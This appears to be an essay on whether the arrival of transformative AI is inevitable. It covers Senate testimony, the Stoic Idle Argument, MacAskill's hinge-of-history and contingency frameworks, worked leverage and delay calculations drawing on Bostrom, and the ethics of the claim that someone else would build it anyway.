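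William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told a Senate subcommittee that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, knew that some experts had called for a pause but didn't think it would happen, and compared AI to a gold rush. Leach argues that the assumption that AI's development was inevitable led senators to dismiss limits on its pace without seriously considering them.

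The hearings show that senators held the belief, but not that they got it from industry or that it changed what they did. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing, and Dally didn't testify until the third. Leach also had no comparison group of legislators who thought AI could be stopped. Blumenthal's prediction was correct, and it didn't make him give up on regulation. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to get a licence. He seems to have thought that regulation could change how AI arrived but not when.

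Leach also points out that industry witnesses contradicted themselves by describing AI as unstoppable while warning that heavy regulation would stifle it. The two claims are compatible only if the witnesses meant that regulation would make the United States lose its lead, which is different from saying that nobody can slow AI down.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argues more broadly that talk of AGI gives AI "a veneer of inevitability", since if one company doesn't build it another supposedly will, and that this gives governments an excuse to do nothing. In its view, promises that AGI is near also attract the investment that keeps development going. The institute doubted that AGI was near and cited a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to achieve it. AI has since advanced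 so fast that this doubt looks like the weakest part of its case. The political argument doesn't depend on it, because governments can use inevitability as an excuse however far away AGI is.

Grace's game shows how such a belief could make itself true. With the numbers she used, a player who puts the chance of catastrophe at *p* should hold back only if it thinks the rival will hold back with a probability of more than

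0.9/*p* − 1

Suppose two governments both put *p* at 60%. Each should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If both put that chance at 70%, both hold back and neither loses anything. If advisers persuade both that the race is unstoppable, and their estimates fall to 30%, both build and each can expect to lose 7 units. The advisers would appear to have been right, even though only the governments' expectations of each other had changed.

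This works only in the middle range of the game, where *p* is between 45% and 90%. There, a joint count of chips could make each government more confident that the other is holding back, even before either agrees to a limit.

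## What would present choices still change if the date were fixed?

Even if no feasible decision could move the date of transformative AI by much, decisions about AI could still matter. The argument that a fixed date would make them pointless uses a kind of reasoning that ancient philosophers knew as the Idle Argument.

In *de Fato*, his treatise on fate from 44 BC, Cicero applies the Idle Argument to a sick person. If you are fated to recover, you will, and if you are fated not to, you won't. Both are true whether or not you call a doctor, so calling one is pointless. The argument got its name because anyone who accepted it would never do anything.

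Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, believed in fate and still rejected the argument. He accepted that some events might be fated whatever anyone does, such as Socrates dying on a particular day. But Laius can't be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman, and Milo can't be fated to wrestle at the Olympic games whether or not he has an opponent. Chrysippus called such outcomes co-fated, meaning they are fated only together with the acts that bring them about. If you will recover because a doctor treats you, you are fated to call the doctor as well as to recover. It doesn't follow from "you will recover" that "you will recover whatever you do".

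Cicero reports that the later philosopher Carneades found this reply too subtle. Carneades argued that if earlier causes settle everything, then nothing is in our power. Some things plainly are in our power, so not everything is fated. That dispute is about free will, whereas claims about AI are about what would happen if people chose differently, so they can be true or false regardless of what causes those choices.

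The argument "AI will arrive in 2030, so there is no point in governments trying to delay it" repeats the mistake. A forecaster may be sure of 2030 only because she is sure that governments won't try to delay AI, in which case the date depends on their inaction. The argument "If we stop, a rival will build it in the same month" avoids the mistake because it makes a claim about what rivals would do, which evidence about them can support or refute.

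A related mistake is to assume that a fixed date means fixed consequences. A town can't change when a hurricane will reach it, but the number of deaths still depends on whether people leave.

Drago accuses believers in inevitability of not acting as if they believed it. Marx thought revolution was a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to help start one. Calvin taught that God had already chosen whom to save but preached constantly. Mechanize thinks full automation is inevitable but is hiring engineers. Chrysippus could defend all three, because an outcome may be fated together with the pamphlet, the sermons or the hiring. But Matthew Barnett and colleagues can't easily use that defence, since they hold that technology will develop roughly the same way whatever people choose. If full automation depends on engineers agreeing to build it, they could change the outcome by refusing together.

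### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", and that humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if it acted wisely in the next few centuries. MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) describes two views that could support this. One is that people can now destroy themselves but are not yet wise enough, or spread across enough planets, to be safe. The other is that some coming technology, usually thought to be AI that surpasses humans, will let the people who control it keep their values in force indefinitely.

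Either view could make the arrival of transformative AI one of the most important events in history, but people may have no influence over an important event. MacAskill measures the influence of a time by the expected good someone can do with a given amount of resources then. A high risk of extinction that nobody could reduce would be only "of historical interest". Someone who thinks AI would arrive even if some builders stopped, because others would replace them, could say the same about its arrival.

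Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, accepted that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's, but similarly questioned whether that should change what anyone does today. A Manchester merchant who foresaw the factories in 1780 might have had no idea how to prepare for them.

MacAskill also doubted that the present is the most influential time in history. He argued that the future may contain so many people that those alive now are very unlikely to be the most influential. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper supposes that only 100 million people are still to come. Raising the probability that people alive now are the most influential from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 would then take evidence about three million times as strong as that from a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance. He also argued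 that influence has been growing over time and will probably keep growing.

Mogensen replies in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022) that the argument from numbers depends on an unusual reading of the hypothesis, and that MacAskill's definition of influence is too ambiguous to support the argument from growth. MacAskill has since changed his mind about AI. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, and he now thinks the world is entering one of its most critical periods.

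Whether the present is the *most* influential time matters mainly to people deciding whether to spend their money now or invest it for later generations. At a real return of 5% a year, an investment grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so MacAskill thinks people who care about the distant future need a good reason not to wait. A fixed and early date for transformative AI would be such a reason, because money left invested until then can't pay for preparations. Acting now could be worthwhile even if some later century turned out to be more influential.

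### Separating arrival from manner

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to work out how much of the future's value depends on a decision. They start with a feature of the world, which can be anything that makes the world better or worse. Let *T* be how long the feature lasts if someone makes the decision, and let Δ*T* and Δ*V* be the differences the decision makes to how long the feature lasts and how much value it adds. Then

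significance = ΔV / ΔT

persistence = T

contingency = ΔT / T

and multiplying the three gives Δ*V*.

Suppose a campaign gets governments to adopt a charter now that guarantees everyone a share of the profits from AI, and the charter lasts 200 years. Without the campaign, they would have adopted the same charter 50 years later, and it would have ended at the same time. The charter's persistence is 200 years, and its contingency on the campaign is 50/200, or 25%. If it produces 3 units of value a year, the campaign adds 3 × 200 × 0.25 = 150 units.

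If the date of AI's arrival is fixed, no decision changes how long the world has AI, so Δ*T* is zero and so is the arrival's contingency. The objection that people have no influence over an overdetermined arrival is therefore correct about the arrival. But the charter has its own contingency, which could still be 25% or even 100%.

The formula works badly when a decision makes something better without making it last longer. For example, safety research might make AI less dangerous without changing the date, and calculating significance would then require dividing by zero. For such cases, MacAskill and colleagues suggest measuring contingency as Δ*V*/*V*, the share of the feature's value due to the decision. If AI would be worth 100 units with the research and 90 without it, the contingency is 10%.

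Someone who thinks the manner of arrival is fixed could argue that governments would adopt the same rules anyway (a claim about contingency) or that different rules would not last (a claim about persistence). Dafoe's theory of military and economic competition supports the second argument, since states that handicapped themselves would fall behind or change course. If competition ended the charter after five years, the campaign would add only 15 units, even if nobody would otherwise have adopted the charter. But if whoever controls the first very powerful AI could keep their values in force for a million years, even a small influence over who controls it would matter enormously.

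People also choose how to use a technology after it has been invented. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to a door that people decide whether to open and then whether to go through. Even if the date of an invention is fixed, people still have to decide whether to use it.

### Calculating leverage

The leverage of a choice is how much it changes the expected value of the future. To calculate it, list the possible outcomes, multiply the change in each outcome's probability by its value, and add up the results:

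L = Δp₁ · v₁ + Δp₂ · v₂ + … + Δpₙ · vₙ

Suppose transformative AI will arrive on 1 January 2030 whatever anyone does. The future is worth 100 units if it goes well and 0 if it goes badly. A law on safety testing would raise the chance that it goes well from 60% to 62%. The law's leverage is 0.02 × 100 − 0.02 × 0 = 2 units, even though the law doesn't change the date.

If the way AI arrives is fixed too, the same companies will build the same systems under the same rules, so the chance that AI goes well stays at 60%. A government could still set up a scheme to support people who lose their jobs.

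| Outcome | Value | Chance without the scheme | Chance with it | Contribution to leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI goes well, and people who lose their jobs keep an income | 100 | 30% | 45% | +15 |
| AI goes well, but many of them become poor | 90 | 30% | 15% | −13.5 |
| AI goes badly | 0 | 40% | 40% | 0 |

The scheme's leverage is 1.5 units. Leverage would be zero only if no choice could affect the probability of any outcome that people care about. Hardly anyone believes that, and a fixed date doesn't imply it.

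These numbers are invented, and two percentage points is a lot for one decision. If going badly means that everyone dies, lowering the risk by two points would save about 164 million lives in expectation, given a world population of 8.2 billion. If 10,000 people had worked to lower it that much, they would have saved an average of 16,400 lives each in expectation. The next person to join would probably add less than the average, because the others would already have done the easiest work. Influence also varies with circumstances, and MacAskill points out that a farmer in the Central African Republic may lack opportunities that are open to others.

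A choice can also have the opposite of its intended effect. If a law has a 70% chance of adding two points and a 30% chance of removing three by driving work to less careful developers, its expected effect is a gain of only half a point. To justify acting, people therefore need both the ability to affect the outcome and a reasonable idea of whether they will improve or worsen it.

### Changing the order of inventions

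Differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. It can include slowing the dangerous ones down, but it doesn't have to, so it remains possible even if every invention will eventually arrive. Drago points out that tools for attacking computers don't, in principle, have to come before tools for defending them.

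Suppose a dangerous kind of AI will arrive in 2030 and a defence against it in 2032, and that each year without the defence carries a 5% risk of disaster. The total risk over the two years is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. If funders move researchers onto the defence so that it is ready by 2030, they remove that risk, even though the AI still arrives in 2030.

However, some defences can't be developed before AGI exists. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects only moderate progress on safety before then, because researchers won't yet know AGI's design. Once they have the system, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then a slowdown. If he is right, much of the useful work before AGI arrives is preparing for that short period, for instance by training researchers and designing tests.

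Some preparations have to be in place before transformative AI arrives. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) warns of new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, and digital beings that deserve moral consideration. It argues that people can't always leave such problems to future AI systems and can do useful work on them now. For example, a legal safeguard against an AI-assisted coup is of little use unless legislators pass it before the coup.

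It can also be hard to tell a protective technology from a dangerous one. A method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more profitable, which attracts investment and could make transformative AI arrive sooner. Safety researchers would have less reason to worry about this if the date were fixed, because their work couldn't change it.

Changing the order of inventions also takes skilled people, and Drago thinks they are scarce enough for their choices to matter. Meta reportedly had to raise a billion-dollar offer to one researcher by another $500 million before he accepted. Drago says Mechanize is itself changing the order by working on full automation before anyone has built tools that would let workers compete with it.

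### What a delay is worth

Even if nobody can change when AGI becomes possible to build, developers might wait before using it widely. Bostrom thinks that date is hard to change because it depends on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition, but that company leaders and governments may have more choice about a pause afterwards. AI counts as transformative only once it transforms the economy, so such a pause would postpone it, and its arrival date would not be strictly fixed. Whether a pause is desirable depends on what people would lose by waiting.

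*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of developing technology quickly. Bostrom estimates that each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives, or about 10²⁹ if minds could run on computers. But galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Any delay that people could realistically cause would be far shorter.

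That conclusion depends on counting people who may never exist. On a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway, speed matters more. Bostrom examines a version that counts only people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find cures for ageing and disease. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if their risk of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching it immediately gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it when

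(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when *x* is below about 97%.

Hardly anyone has to choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety improves with time. In his models, launching as soon as possible is usually best when the initial risk is low. At higher risks, waiting is better, but mostly for less than ten years unless the risk is very high and safety improves slowly. If safety improves very slowly, waiting barely reduces the risk while people continue to die.

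In a simplified version of the trade-off, launching now carries a 20% risk that everyone dies, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk to 18%, which raises the chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 82%, an increase of one fortieth. Bostrom's basic model assumes that one person in 40 dies each year before launch, so the gain and the loss cancel out, and there is no reason to wait.

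But the assumption that one person in 40 dies each year is too high for the next few years. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or one in 130. Most of the deaths behind the 40-year average will come later, when today's young people are old. At the actual death rate, waiting is worthwhile for about ten years, by which time the risk has fallen to 7%. The best wait is somewhat shorter because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but the corrected rate still favors waiting most of a decade over launching immediately.

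Earlier AI would also save fewer people than the death rate suggests, since it would not end every death on the day it arrived. A year's delay would lead to at most 62 million additional deaths, while one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 82 million expected deaths. So even if only people alive today count, a year's delay would save lives in expectation if it reduced the risk by a full point. Developers and governments would have to use the year to make AI safer, because otherwise the delay would only lead to more deaths.

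Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to leaving out future generations, whom many people care about. He also thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom says his calculations don't imply a policy by themselves, and he has left other ethical perspectives for later work. He also warns that if a pause came too early, people might be unwilling to pause again when it mattered, and that a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI development into secret military programmes.

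A delay of a year or two therefore looks worthwhile on either ethical view if the risk is more than a few per cent and people use the time well. The choice of view matters much more for a delay of several decades, because many people alive today would die before it ended.

### If others would do it anyway

Even if full automation is inevitable, that is no reason to speed it up. Matthew Barnett and colleagues conclude that people should speed it up because it is coming anyway, but their real reason is the great good they expect from it, including medical cures that could extend billions of lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain. That reason would be just as strong if automation were not inevitable.

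Inevitability does seem to offer an excuse, however, and Drago objects that people use it to avoid blame for speeding up harmful technologies. The excuse that somebody else would have done it is much older than AI. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job researching them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly.

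Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one example, 100 armed bandits come upon 100 villagers, each with a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each leaves one villager hungry. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, all the villagers still go hungry, but none can notice the difference any one bandit makes. Glover argued that each bandit is still responsible for a share of the harm.

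AI researchers are often in the bandits' position. In the model of five independent laboratories, one resignation delays transformative AI by about 14 hours. If AI would end the 170,000 deaths a day, that delay would mean about 99,000 more deaths. If the extra time would instead go into making AI safer, losing it by staying could matter just as much. In either case the researcher's choice makes a difference, although it is a tiny part of the total.

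In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discussed acts that make no difference to the outcome. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither person makes him worse off, since he would have died anyway. Yet Parfit held that both act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm someone. He held responsible the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

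If five laboratories are about to release equally dangerous systems in the same month, the group that causes the harm under Parfit's principle is all five. Each can truthfully say that the others would have gone ahead, but the five together can't use that excuse. The principle doesn't identify any good that one laboratory would achieve by stopping alone, so critics could fairly call it a weak reason to stop. It is a better reason to seek an agreement with the other four, who belong to the same group.

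If engineers can't be blamed for harm that would have happened without them, they also can't claim credit for cures that would have arrived without them. The Mechanize essay invites engineers to help bring about enormous benefits, so it can't consistently excuse the risks by saying those engineers are replaceable.

George's case also shows that someone can be replaceable for one purpose but not for another. If he takes the job and works slowly, the weapons will arrive later than if his eager rival takes it. A careful engineer might not change when a laboratory finishes its model, but she might notice a fault that her replacement would have missed. This is a respectable reason to join a laboratory, but it is also a convenient one for anybody who wants the job, so she would need some evidence that she is more careful than her replacement would be and that her employer would listen when she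 found a fault.
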